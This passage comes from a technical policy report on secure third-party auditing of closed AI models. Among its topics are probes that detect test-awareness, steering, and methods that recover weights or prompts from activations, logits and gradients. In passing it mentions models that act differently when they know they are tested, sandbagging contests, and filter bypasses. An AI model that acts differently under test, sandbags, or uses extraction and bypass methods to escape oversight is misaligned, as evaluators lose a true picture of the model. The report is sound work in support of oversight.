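where A is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. Suppose that x and y contain two numbers each and an outsider sees three pairs:

| Input x | Output y |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (3, −1) |
| (0, 1) | (2, 2) |

The first row gives b = (1, −1). Subtracting b from the other two outputs leaves (2, 0) and (1, 3), which are the two columns of A, so the outsider now has the whole layer. Real activations are less simple, but any three inputs that don't lie on one line would work. In general, a layer of width d has d² + d unknown numbers and each input-output pair supplies d equations, so d + 1 suitable pairs determine it.

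At a width of 4,096, that means 4,097 pairs for almost 16.8 million weights. The model produces a pair for every token it reads, so about 3,000 words of text could be enough. The last layer also becomes easier to recover, because an outsider who sees both the hidden vectors and the logits knows G and can solve for W itself.

*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. It studies a kind of encrypted computation in which the customer's machine carries out the nonlinear steps. This makes the computation tens of times faster but reveals to the customer the numbers that enter and leave the linear layers.

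Developers of such systems had tried to protect the weights by shuffling each list of activations into a random order. Even a list of 100 numbers has about 10^157 possible orders, too many to guess. But two nearly identical computations produce nearly identical numbers, and Li and colleagues used this to match the shuffled lists to each other. They recovered close copies of the weights for about $1 in queries. The rows and columns of the recovered weights were still in an unknown order, but the copied layers computed the same results.

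### What makes extraction harder

An auditor would rarely see as much as the customer in that experiment. The test-awareness probe reads activations at one point in the model, which supplies only one side of each pair. Recording them at two points might not be enough. A language model consists of large blocks, each containing several linear layers with other operations between them. If the interface hides the values inside a block, the auditor no longer has a simple set of linear equations to solve.

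Extraction can still succeed when intermediate values are hidden. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) attacked a part of the block in which a nonlinear function sits between two linear layers. They could feed any numbers into this part and read the exact output, but could not see the values in between. With 8,193 queries to small image classifiers, they recovered the directions of the first layer's weights. The average alignment with the true directions was 0.92 for one common nonlinear function and 0.94 for another, where 1 is perfect. When they replaced the original part with one built from these directions, the classifier gave the same answer as before more than 92 percent of the time.

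The attack needs far more queries for larger models. One set of measurements takes 2d² + 1 queries, where d is the model's width, so it takes 8,193 queries at a width of 64 and about 33.6 million at a width of 4,096. Limiting queries could therefore be effective. Rounding the outputs or adding noise was less reliable. Both greatly reduced recovery at first, but the average alignment returned to between 0.91 and 0.92 once the researchers adapted their measurements.

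Hasan and Vassilev also needed to choose the numbers that entered the layer, whereas a customer can only send text. Letting an auditor replace an activation with any list of numbers comes closer to that level of control. Strengthening or weakening one direction gives the auditor much less freedom, so a developer could allow the steering used in the test-awareness check without allowing arbitrary replacement.

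Probe scores can also reveal activations, because the auditor chooses each probe's coefficients. Someone who ran 4,096 suitably different probes on the same prompt could solve for the entire activation. An interface that returns only scores is therefore much safer if it also tracks how many it returns.

### Imitating the model

An outsider may be able to copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training another model, typically a smaller one, on the original's outputs. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) separates this kind of copying from recovering weights or architecture, which it ranks among the most technically difficult forms of extraction. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that an imitation can still do serious damage, since its owner can study it offline or fine-tune it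 for harmful purposes.

Ordinary answers are enough to distill a model, and every paying customer can already collect them. Logits make each query more informative because a full list includes the model's scores for perhaps 100,000 alternatives to the token it picked. But an audit of a few thousand prompts would provide far less training data than a large customer account could collect over months.

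The auditor's outputs may also be more valuable because even the lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose includes the model's written reasoning and a version without refusal training. Someone who distilled from these could copy reasoning that customers never see, or produce an imitation that had never learned to refuse. The risk depends mostly on how much text gets out, and withholding activations would do little to reduce it.

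### Design and training secrets

Developers also try to keep their design choices secret, and much less data is enough to reveal some of these. A raw activation is a list of numbers whose length is the model's width, so a single activation reveals the width. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, since most known models of that width are about that size. The total could be much higher if the model used only some of its parameters for each token. They didn't think knowing the width would help a competitor improve its own model.

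Training methods and safeguards are more sensitive. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations led researchers to badly translated training examples, and an outsider with the same descriptions would have learned something about Anthropic's data. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and inspect its safety filters may learn how to bypass them. Such findings are often the purpose of an audit, so a developer has to control who receives them, for example through confidentiality agreements, rather than restrict the auditor to less revealing numbers.

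### Recovering the text behind an activation

Activations can also expose the words that someone typed. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for standard language models, two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. They also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike. The proof means that an activation contains enough information to identify its prompt, but not that anyone can find the prompt quickly. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the remaining difficulty as computing the prompt efficiently.

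Nikolaou and colleagues built a method that recovers a prompt from the activations at every token. It works through the text in order, testing possible tokens until the model produces a matching activation. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds. It also exactly recovered every 10-token prompt tested on compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These are short texts and fairly small models, and the attacker must be able to run the model on each guess. A remote auditor might be able to, because the audit interface runs the model on whatever prompts the auditor submits.

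In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) consider an auditor who keeps activations and tries to read them later. Using the model's weights, they recovered a 4,112-token medical question from the middle-layer activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The recovered text scored about 87 out of 100 for matching tokens.

Dong and colleagues trained a second model to translate activations into text without the original model's weights, using prompts for which they had both the text and the activations. When short prompts resembled its training examples, it recovered 61 percent of them exactly. It did worse on longer and less familiar texts, and in one test on long coding prompts its output was meaningless. They also tried four defences, including lower numerical precision and added noise, but none stopped the attack without badly reducing the original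 model's usefulness.

Earlier methods had done much worse on language models. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to nonlinear effects that grow stronger with depth and cause many meaningless inputs to produce similar activations. But Dong and colleagues' result at the middle layer shows that reading a deep layer instead of a shallow one isn't a reliable safeguard. Logits have the same problem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the uniqueness proof to a model's output probabilities, and cites earlier work that often recovered prompts from them in practice.

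This matters when auditors study real use, but not when they write their own prompts, because then they already know the text. For the test-awareness check, they might record activations from real work, which may include customers' medical questions or unpublished code. Nikolaou and colleagues call activations "the prompt in disguise" and argue that anyone who stores them should protect them like the original text. Deleting the prompts but keeping the activations would not make such a dataset anonymous.

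### Which losses should a developer worry about?

An audit's results are unlikely to leak a complete copy of the weights, which would be the worst loss. A test-awareness probe run on 1,000 prompts returns 1,000 scores, far too few to determine the 16.8 million weights in one linear layer of width 4,096. Full logits could expose the last layer, and a large collection of matching inputs and outputs could expose others. But nobody in the work described here extracted a whole modern commercial model this way.

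An attacker could more realistically get the weights by breaking out of the auditor's part of the system and reaching the weights file than by calculating them from activations and output scores. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) includes model theft and the removal of data among the threats to remote evaluations, and names states among the likely attackers.

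A good imitation of the model would probably be the next most damaging loss, but an audit adds little to that risk unless it releases large amounts of text that customers can't obtain. An audit could much more easily expose design details, weaknesses in safeguards and customers' conversations. Knowing how to bypass a safeguard could help someone cause harm, and leaked conversations would hurt people who had no part in the audit. The developer can reduce the risk of leaking conversations by running the probe on customer data inside its own systems and releasing only combined results, such as the share of conversations that score above a certain level.

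## How do statistical agencies let outsiders analyse data they cannot take away?

Statistical agencies have long released combined results while withholding the records behind them. But researchers need records about individual people and businesses to answer many questions, such as how schooling affects later earnings. Removing names does not make these records anonymous, because a combination of age, job and district may fit only one person. Agencies therefore built secure research data centres, which are controlled rooms or remote desktops where approved researchers analyse confidential data they cannot remove.

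The United States had 37 of these centres in February 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*. America's DataHub (2023), a research consortium, had counted 33. The centres hold data from the Census Bureau and 16 other federal agencies, including tax, social security and birth records, according to Ohio State University's *OSU Federal Statistics Research Data Center*. Outside researchers have completed or are working on more than 600 projects with the Census Bureau's own restricted data, and the bureau publishes a list of them.

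The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Secure Research Service. More than 6,000 people are accredited to use it, and about 1,900 of them are active at any time, on some 800 projects. These figures come from *Office for National Statistics (ONS)*, published by ADR UK, a partnership that helps fund the service.

### One researcher's route

Suppose an economist wants to know whether pupils who often change schools earn less as adults. The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public bodies share the necessary records for research once they have removed identifying details. The researcher, the project and the place where the work is done must each be accredited, as the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework* explains.

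ONS asks applicants for personal accreditation to have a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research experience. The economist takes a free course on data security, passes a test and signs a declaration to protect confidentiality. Their name then normally goes on a public register. A less experienced colleague can get provisional accreditation if a supervisor at the same organisation accepts responsibility for any breach. Full accreditation lasts five years, so the economist can use it for later projects.

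The project goes through a separate review. Officials check that the research is feasible, ethical and in the public interest, and the department that owns the data may also have to agree. Three members of a national panel then consider the application, and the UK Statistics Authority requires at least one of them to be independent.

The most restrictive dataset in the project determines where the economist may work. Some data are available only in a safe room at an ONS office or in a SafePod, a small secure room usually at a university. The economist can access other data from the office or even home if their employer meets ONS's security standards. ONS forbids access from abroad, bans phones except for login codes, and monitors all use.

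Once logged in, the economist can open the records and run as many analyses as they like in Python, R or Stata, but can't export a file directly. Everything that leaves the protected environment, which is called egress, passes through ONS staff. They apply disclosure control, the rules and checks that stop released results from revealing the confidential material behind them. ONS keeps each export request, including the files, until five years after it archives the project.

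ONS has stricter rules for machine learning. Researchers may take out tables, charts and code from such work, but may not bring trained model files in or out. The same rule would complicate the test-awareness check, because a probe is a small trained model. The auditor could train a probe inside and take out its scores, but couldn't save it for the developer's next model or bring in one trained elsewhere.

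A researcher who breaks the access rules can lose access and face further sanctions. An earlier British network, the Administrative Data Research Network, treated any breach of procedure as a serious incident. Under ADRN (2015), researchers entered an agreement meant to ensure that they and their employers understood the penalties. In the American centres, people who use Census Bureau data swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality, and breaking it can lead to up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

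### How long it takes

ONS publishes its waiting times every quarter. The figures below are in working days and cover October 2025 to September 2026, except for the last row.

| Stage | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| From application to project approval | 50 | 56 |
| From approval to access to the data | 17 | 33 |
| Checking and releasing a set of results | 5 | 8 |
| Checking and releasing a set of results, July to September 2026 | 11 | 13 |

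The approval figure includes time researchers spend answering queries. Without that time, the median falls to 33 days. ONS attributes the recent slowdown in checking results to a shortage of resources in the team. It had apologised for similar delays earlier, in its *Service updates*, while preparing to move users to a newer system. According to ADR UK's *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service*, the newer system has since stopped accepting new applications for outside research, and the older service will continue indefinitely.

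These times are far too long for an audit before a model's release, when outside evaluators may have 20 business days or as little as a week. An audit service would therefore have to vet people and approve broad types of work in advance, so that only unusual requests need a new decision.

The wait for exported results would matter less if auditors could view their results inside the room. If they had to export each result before planning the next experiment, they could complete four rounds in 20 days with a median wait of five days, but only one with a wait of 11 days. With a desktop inside, they could run hundreds of experiments and submit one file at the end.

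### The Five Safes

Agencies in several countries now describe these controls using the Five Safes, a framework developed at ONS. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) traces it to a 2003 proposal for a research data centre at ONS. The proposal covered projects, people, settings and outputs. ONS had added data by 2008, and the framework later became known as the Five Safes. The table adapts its five questions to a model audit.

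| Dimension | What an agency asks | What an audit service could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Does this safety question need internal access? |
| People | Will the users handle the data properly? | Are the auditors competent, and do they have ties to a rival developer? |
| Settings | How much protection does the environment give? | Can the auditor's code reach the weights file or the internet? |
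| Data | Is the level of detail right for the project? | Which layers, model versions and customer conversations does the check require? |
| Outputs | Could the results reveal confidential information? | How many scores, activations and words may leave, and who checks them? |

Green and Ritchie describe the five as scales that an agency can adjust together. If it puts a dataset on the open internet, it has no control over users, so it has to make the data fully anonymous. If it offers the same dataset in a secure facility, it may need to remove little more than names, because training, isolation and output checks provide the remaining protection. A model developer could make the same trade-off by leaving the model intact for auditors and relying on a secure room and output checks to protect it.

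Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, object that the framework sets no standard for how safe is safe enough. An agency can follow it and declare a dataset safe without testing whether an attacker could identify anyone. They contrast this with cryptography, where engineers judge a key by what kind of attacker it can resist and until what date it should hold.

They also doubt that strong controls in one dimension can make up for weak ones in another, and compare the framework to a house of cards. A dishonest researcher can describe a harmless project and then use the data for something else. On a remote desktop, they can also capture the screen and extract the data automatically. In a locked room, they can take roughly what they can remember. Culnane and two colleagues had earlier shown that even this could be enough to target an individual in one ONS record-linkage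 system.

Green and Ritchie reply that these critics treat "safe" as an absolute standard, though it was never meant as one. They agree that the dimensions depend on each other, so they say agencies should assess them together. They also defend the framework's lack of numerical measures, arguing that no common unit can measure both the value of a project and the honesty of a researcher, and that even precise estimates of disclosure risk depend on guesses about what an attacker knows and wants. They accept that an agency can use the framework badly, and call one government body's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" meaningless.

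*The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie, 2025) separates the Five Safes framework into a theory of what disclosure risk consists of and a loose set of guidelines for managing it. Culnane and colleagues' objection is most convincing against the guidelines, because someone still has to decide how much risk to accept and the five headings don't help with that decision.

An audit service could be more exact about some of the Five Safes. RAND's security levels already specify the kind of attacker that a setting should withstand. For outputs, a developer can compare how many numbers leave with how many an outsider would need to reconstruct part of the model. No similar calculation can establish whether an auditor will keep a secret, so the service would still have to judge that. It would make sense to organise the decisions around the Five Safes and set explicit limits wherever measurement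 is possible.

### Sending code instead of people

Some agencies use remote execution, which lets researchers analyse data without seeing it. Researchers send code to be run on the data and receive only the results. The Luxembourg Income Study, which collects household surveys from many countries, has used this approach for decades. In one of the project's working papers, Coder (2000) explains that it gave researchers remote access because national agencies had supplied much of the data on condition that nobody would copy or redistribute it.

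The study's current system is called LISSY. A researcher registers for a year's access, writes a program in R, SAS, SPSS or Stata, and submits it through a web page. LISSY runs the program on the data and usually returns aggregate results within a couple of minutes, according to LIS, the organisation behind the study. The researcher never sees an individual record. The system archives each user's jobs and, according to LIS's *Job Submission*, sends results only to the user's registered email address.

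Automation makes this speed possible. LISSY checks whether a program might print individual values and holds suspicious jobs until a person has reviewed them. LIS also tells users to avoid particular commands, such as "print" in SAS and "list" in Stata. Banning commands is not enough by itself, because the average for a group containing only one household is that household's value. An audit interface would have the same problem with probes, because an auditor can reconstruct a whole activation from enough permitted scores.

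Specialists disagree about whether to put stricter controls on outputs or on researchers. Green and Ritchie describe a 2011 study by Bleninger and colleagues that found risks in the outputs of remote job systems and proposed restricting those outputs. Ritchie later argued that researchers' behaviour was the real problem and that controls on people might work better. His argument suits a small group of well-trained statisticians, but training an auditor doesn't stop an attacker who takes over the auditor's account. An audit service would therefore need technical limits on outputs as well.

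Agencies can check everything by hand, but this is expensive. sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, guidance from a group that maintains disclosure-control software, explains that researchers often submit several versions of an analysis before finding one that works. The agency can't tell in advance which version will matter, so it has to check them all. Auditors also work by trial and error, as the blue team did in the sandbagging contest.

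OpenSAFELY reduces some of this trial and error by letting researchers write their code on dummy data, which are invented records with the same structure as the real ones. A team led from the University of Oxford created it in 2020 to study COVID-19 using the health records of patients in England, and its first large study used the records of more than 17 million adults. Once researchers have written their code, they submit it to run where the real records are held. Staff check the results before release, and the project publishes the code and a log of every run.

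An open model could replace dummy data in an audit. The auditor could test the code for the "this is a test" probe on Llama, fix the errors, and then submit it to run on the closed model. This would save time on the developer's machines, but the auditor still wouldn't know which layer of the closed model to examine or whether the probe would give false alarms there. Finding out would take several runs on the closed model, so a system that returns results in minutes is much more useful than one that takes days.

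The public log may be even more useful in an audit than in health research. If an independent body kept it, a developer couldn't delete a failed test or deny that an auditor had requested one. But publishing a test's code immediately would be a mistake, because the developer could train the model to pass. The log could show at once that a test took place and reveal its contents later.

### How data left UK Biobank

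Approval and a secure platform don't prevent theft if researchers can still export files without a check. UK Biobank is a charity that holds health information on about 500,000 volunteers. In April 2026, sellers advertised its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. The charity learned of one listing from an anonymous email and then found two more.

UK Biobank had let approved researchers download data without names since 2012. In mid-2024 it moved almost all of them to a cloud platform that restricted downloads of records about individual participants. Researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked those files for participants' records. UK Biobank (2026) believes that in all three cases someone altered tables of these records and then exported them.

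In two of the cases, the person who took the data had no approval to use it. A postgraduate researcher used a colleague's login details, and a temporary employee got in through a registered researcher's account. The lead researchers at the hospitals involved gave these explanations, and the charity's committee acknowledges that it had limited opportunity to verify events independently. Alibaba, which owns the marketplace, removed the listings. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, and has banned the researchers and institutions involved.

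UK Biobank first announced daily monitoring and a strict limit on the size of exported files in *A message to our participants*. By June it had decided to keep the platform closed until it could check outputs, at first by hand and then with an automated system planned for early 2027. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the platform would reopen in phases, with fuller checks on researchers and institutions and more active monitoring for violations.

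UK Biobank's committee is probably too optimistic in expecting output checks to make a repeat impossible. A check could catch someone exporting a table of participants but wouldn't stop them from photographing a screen or borrowing a login. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that reviewing researchers before they get access is not enough, and that oversight must continue while they use the data. The two shared accounts support this view, since vetting cannot screen out people the reviewers never saw.

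The case also fits Culnane and colleagues' "house of cards" comparison, because once someone had a working login, the controls on people and projects no longer helped, and there was no output check to stop the export. An audit service would need to confirm the user's identity during each session and inspect any outputs that leave.

File-size limits should protect terabytes of model weights better than they protect health records, because a damaging table about thousands of patients can fit in an ordinary file. But a small file could still contain a customer's conversation or instructions for getting around a safety filter.

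### Many people's records, one company's model

Statistical agencies protect individuals in large part by combining their records. An average income for 1,000 households reveals little about any one of them. Averaging probe scores over 1,000 customer conversations protects the customers in a similar way, but it doesn't give the model the same protection, because all 1,000 scores depend on the same weights and each new result can reveal more about them.

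An audit service would have to keep track of results across auditors. One team might be allowed to record the numbers entering a layer, and another the numbers leaving it. Each set could be fairly harmless alone, but together they could reveal the layer's weights. Agencies also worry about combinations of published tables, but their disclosures are usually spread over many people's records, whereas a developer has to consider the combined effect of everything released about a single model.

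Small leaks matter less for weights than for personal records, because publishing one person's medical record is a serious breach, while a single weight out of billions is almost worthless. A developer can tolerate some leakage of weights if the total stays far below what extraction would require. It can't tolerate similar leaks of customers' conversations or the details of its safeguards.

A statistical agency can remove identifying details, such as names, and still leave economists with useful data, but there is no good equivalent for model weights. If a developer removes or changes part of a model to protect it, the auditor is no longer examining the model that customers use. The developer can still limit which layers the auditor reads, but this may hide the layer where a problem is visible.

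The largest difference between these arrangements and a model audit is who runs the facility. ONS has no obvious stake in whether pupils who change schools earn less. The department that supplied the school records might, and an unwelcome study could stall while awaiting its approval. In a model audit, the developer could be the data owner, the facility operator and the subject of the research at once. It could reject a project, slow down the machines or withhold an embarrassing result on the grounds that the result reveals too much.

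ONS keeps copies of output requests to protect the people in the data. If a developer kept the same records of an audit, it would learn the auditor's prompts, probes and suspicions, and could use them to prepare its next model. The ONS and LISSY systems offer no ready solution, because there is little reason to hide a researcher's code from the agency that holds the data.

An audit service could take some of these powers away from the developer. An independent panel could approve auditors and projects, and an independent checker could decide which results auditors may take out. The developer could point out a specific leak, but would have to give the checker its reasons in writing. The European Union's Digital Services Act is a closer precedent than official statistics, because regulators, not the platforms being studied, vet the researchers who request platform data.

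Even with an independent panel, the developer would still control the machines. It could gain a great deal by loading a better-behaved model for the audit, and vetting the auditor and checking the outputs would not reveal the switch. An economist can usually trust ONS to load the real school records because ONS gains nothing by substituting others.

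## Can auditors run probes through an interface that hides the weights?

LISSY and OpenSAFELY run a researcher's code beside the confidential records and return only the results. A developer could protect its weights the same way, by running the auditor's code beside the model. Researchers at Northeastern University and elsewhere have built a service that does this for open models, and an auditor could train the test-awareness probe on it today. But its builders had no need to keep weights secret, so the developer of a closed model would have to change the service a lot before using it.

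### From structured access to a research interface

Hiding a model's weights behind an interface was first proposed as a way to control what customers do with the model, not to help auditors. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, proposed that developers let people use an AI system without giving them copies of it. The developer could then limit what people do with the system and stop them from evading those limits by modifying or reverse engineering it. Shevlane thought cloud services were the best way to do this because they give the developer more control than software on a customer's own hardware. But such a service also hides the model from safety researchers.

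Bau's *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024) traced the proposal for a research interface to a 2023 report by Bucknall and Trager, who had analysed the methods AI researchers were using. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) listed fine-tuning, older versions and model internals among the kinds of access that outside scrutiny requires, and noted that a developer can offer some of this through an interface without giving out weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still found the available interfaces too shallow and inflexible for much research and evaluation.

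Tlaie and Farrell's 2025 proposal focused on security. They objected that black-box testing mostly amounts to asking a model whether it is safe, and they examined how outsiders could inspect a model's internals remotely without exposing it to theft. A working interface already existed by then, but its builders were mainly trying to solve a different problem.

### How NNsight and NDIF run an experiment

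Anyone can download the largest open models, but few academics can run them. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on specialised processors. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 papers on model internals. About 61 percent of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, even though much better open models were available.

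NNsight is a software library for writing experiments on a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps large models loaded on shared machines and runs NNsight experiments there.

In one NNsight example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three numbers inside one layer to 10. The model then continues with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher writes this experiment in a few lines of Python on an ordinary computer that does not hold the weights. NNsight records the instructions as an intervention graph, a list of operations and where they attach to the model's computation, instead of carrying them out immediately.

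The graph attaches to the model through getters and setters. A getter takes a value from the model's computation into the researcher's, and a setter puts a value from the researcher's computation back into the model's. If the model has values V and operations A, and the researcher adds values V′ and operations A′, then

getters ⊆ V × A′

setters ⊆ V′ × A

Each getter passes one of the model's values to one of the researcher's operations, and each setter passes one of the researcher's values to one of the model's operations. A probe needs only a getter to read the activation h. Steering needs both. A getter reads h, the researcher's operations compute h − αp, and a setter replaces h with the result so that later layers use the changed value. The combined graph can't contain loops, so a value from layer 30 can't determine a change at layer 10 in the same pass, because the model has to compute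 layer 10 first.

NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file, and NDIF passes it to the machines that hold the model. The model may be so large that each processor holds only a slice of the weights. As the model processes the prompt, the server runs the researcher's operations between the model's own. When the run ends, the researcher receives only the values that the code marked with ".save()", which in the example is the model's output.

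Running the experiment on the server that hosts the model also saves time. Petals, an older system, sends activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then back to the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found NDIF much faster on such experiments because it edits the activations on the server and can return a single summary number. This design suits confidential models too, since outsiders can't reconstruct anything from activations they never receive.

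### What a closed model would need

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say a key limitation of their system, NDIF, is that it does not provide access to closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude. They think companies could technically support the system while keeping their weights secret, and encourage them to do so. But in its current form, NDIF would not keep weights secret from its users.

NDIF's project page lists model parameters among the things researchers can access. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, users work with a copy of the parameters. This prevents one user's experiment from damaging the model for others, but the copy contains the same numbers, and a user could mark it for saving. Saving the weights is harmless with Llama, because the user could have downloaded them anyway. With a closed model it would be theft, so the service would have to block every getter that reads weights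 directly.

The service would also have to restrict indirect ways of recovering the weights. A user who reads the numbers entering and leaving a linear layer can solve for its weights. Gradients reveal them even faster. If a layer computes y = Ax + b, the gradient of the first number in y with respect to x is the first row of A. The service could still let auditors compute how the model's final answer changes with its input, because that calculation combines the effects of all the layers.

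To write an NNsight experiment, a user downloads a "meta" version of the model, which has its structure but no weights. For a closed model, this would reveal the number of layers, their widths and much of the design. A developer could instead publish a simplified map with labels such as "the activation two-thirds of the way through", and match each label to the real location on the server. Auditors would lose some precision and would have to trust the developer to match the labels correctly.

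Bau proposes contracts that forbid users from extracting weights, and a limit on how fast data can leave the system. Legitimate work on NDIF needs only small downloads, so the limit could be low enough that all the users together would need months or years to extract the weights of a very large model. Bau also suggests that a neutral organisation could host models for developers who don't trust each other. That would take some control away from the developer under audit. It would also require the developer to put its weights on another organisation's machines, which would have to be as secure as its own.

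Developers have similar systems for their own staff. Anthropic's Garçon, described in 2021, lets researchers inspect large models on a remote cluster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that Garçon lets researchers run any code they like, so several users can't safely share one copy of a model. Garçon's existence suggests that developers are reluctant to serve outsiders less because activations are hard to read remotely than because it is hard to trust the people reading them.

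The closest public trial on a closed model was a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August 2026. It did not involve probes. Partners included the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit auditing organisation. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the deployment and looks ahead to larger clusters and "deferred execution frameworks that mask internal model architecture". NNsight already defers execution, but it doesn't mask the architecture. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place.

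### One audit through the interface

Suppose a developer has fixed these problems and lets an auditor run the test-awareness probe on a closed model. The model has 60 layers and a width of 4,096. The auditor writes and labels 2,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are plainly safety tests and 1,000 look like ordinary work. They set aside 200 of each kind and make sure none of these 400 is a reworded version of a prompt in the other 1,600.

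The auditor's program has the server run all 2,000 prompts and read the activation at layer 40 on the last token of each. This produces 2,000 lists of 4,096 numbers each. The server uses 1,600 of the lists to train the probe, which consists of the coefficients p and the constant b. It then applies the probe to the other 400 and counts how many the probe sorts correctly. Suppose the count is 372, or 93 percent.

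| Item | Size | Does it leave the server? |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 8,192,000 numbers, about 16 megabytes | No |
| Probe | 4,097 numbers | No |
| Scores on the 400 held-out prompts | 400 numbers | No |
| Accuracy | One number, 93 percent | Yes |

The auditor needs the held-out prompts because the probe has more coefficients than there are training examples, so it could probably sort all 1,600 training prompts perfectly even if their labels were random. To check for mistakes, the auditor can shuffle the training labels and repeat the run. Accuracy on the held-out prompts should then fall to about 50 percent. With 400 held-out prompts, the margin of error on the original 93 percent accuracy is about 2.5 percentage points.

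The auditor should also train a simple classifier on the words of the prompts, which doesn't require access to the model. If that classifier reaches 92 percent, the probe may only be detecting that tests contain phrases such as "choose the correct option". A better set of prompts would use similar wording for both kinds of prompt.

When a probe fails, a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether the errors were mostly missed tests or false alarms, or which prompts caused them. The auditor might also want to try all 60 layers. Picking the highest of the 60 accuracy figures would exaggerate the probe's performance unless the auditor confirmed the result on prompts not used to make the choice.

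The server should keep the probe after the run, so that the auditor can use it during a real safety evaluation or steer the model along the probe's direction p without downloading p. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have this kind of steering. In the follow-up run, the server would subtract αp from the activations at layer 40 while the model answers a set of safety tests. The auditor would then need either the answers or a grader on the server that returns the share of deceptive ones. Returning only the share reveals much less, but the auditor has to trust a grader whose mistakes they can't see.

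### An architecture for closed models

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a system designed from the start for models with secret weights. It is meant to let outsiders look for faults that black-box tests can't reliably detect, such as hidden abilities, covert mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that a developer has not properly removed.

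The design has three components. A standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the auditor signals to analyse without exposing the raw parameters. Confidential computing runs the model inside secure enclaves to protect the weights while they are in use. A "governed egress pipeline" controls what leaves, to limit extraction. In the probe audit, the interface would supply the activations at layer 40, the enclave would hold the model during the run, and the pipeline would release the 93 percent figure but keep the activations inside.

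The paper includes a formal threat model and an analysis of the remaining risks. It also describes three ways to deploy the system, each distributing trust differently, in the hope that more developers will accept at least one. For example, a company that refuses to place its weights with a neutral host may still agree to run an enclave in its own building.

The paper describes confidential computing as ready for production, but its proposed instrumentation interface still has to be built and tested. It recommends a limited pilot facility. This is a sensible start, because encrypting the whole computation would achieve little if the interface let a user save the weights.

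Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested a similar design. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the trial in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Both work for Tinfoil, which provided the enclave platform. The interface lets auditors record activations, steer the model, obtain gradients with respect to the input, and study expert routing, which is how some models choose the parts of the network that process each token. The trial used GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, and read its activations with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute.

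The trial showed that such a system can handle a very large model, at some cost in speed. McCann-Sayles and Verma give these times for a comparison of different configurations:

| How the model ran | Without confidential computing | With confidential computing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recorded sequences off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recorded sequences off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

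For GLM-5.1, confidential computing added 6.7 percent overhead in normal operation and 33.4 percent with vllm-lens. The difference comes from how vllm-lens reads activations. Normally, the processor saves time by replaying a recorded sequence of operations for each token. A replay would skip the tool's code, so vllm-lens turns replay off. The machine then sends many more messages between its main processor and its AI chips, and confidential computing encrypts each one.

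Encryption caused the smaller part of the delay. With vllm-lens alone, the model took about 3.5 times as long as normal, and with confidential computing as well, it was almost five times slower. That is easily fast enough for an audit of 2,000 prompts, but continuous monitoring of millions of customer conversations would need a more efficient tool. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the recordings only for the layers that the auditor wants to read.

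### Putting a limit on extraction

A service can limit extraction without predicting every attack, by counting the bits it releases. Let W be the weights and R everything that the auditor receives. Then

I(W; R) ≤ H(R) ≤ B

where I(W; R) is the amount of information that the results carry about the weights, H(R) is the total information in the results, and B is the largest number of bits that the service will release. The inequality holds however clever the auditor's code is, because a message can't carry more information than it contains.

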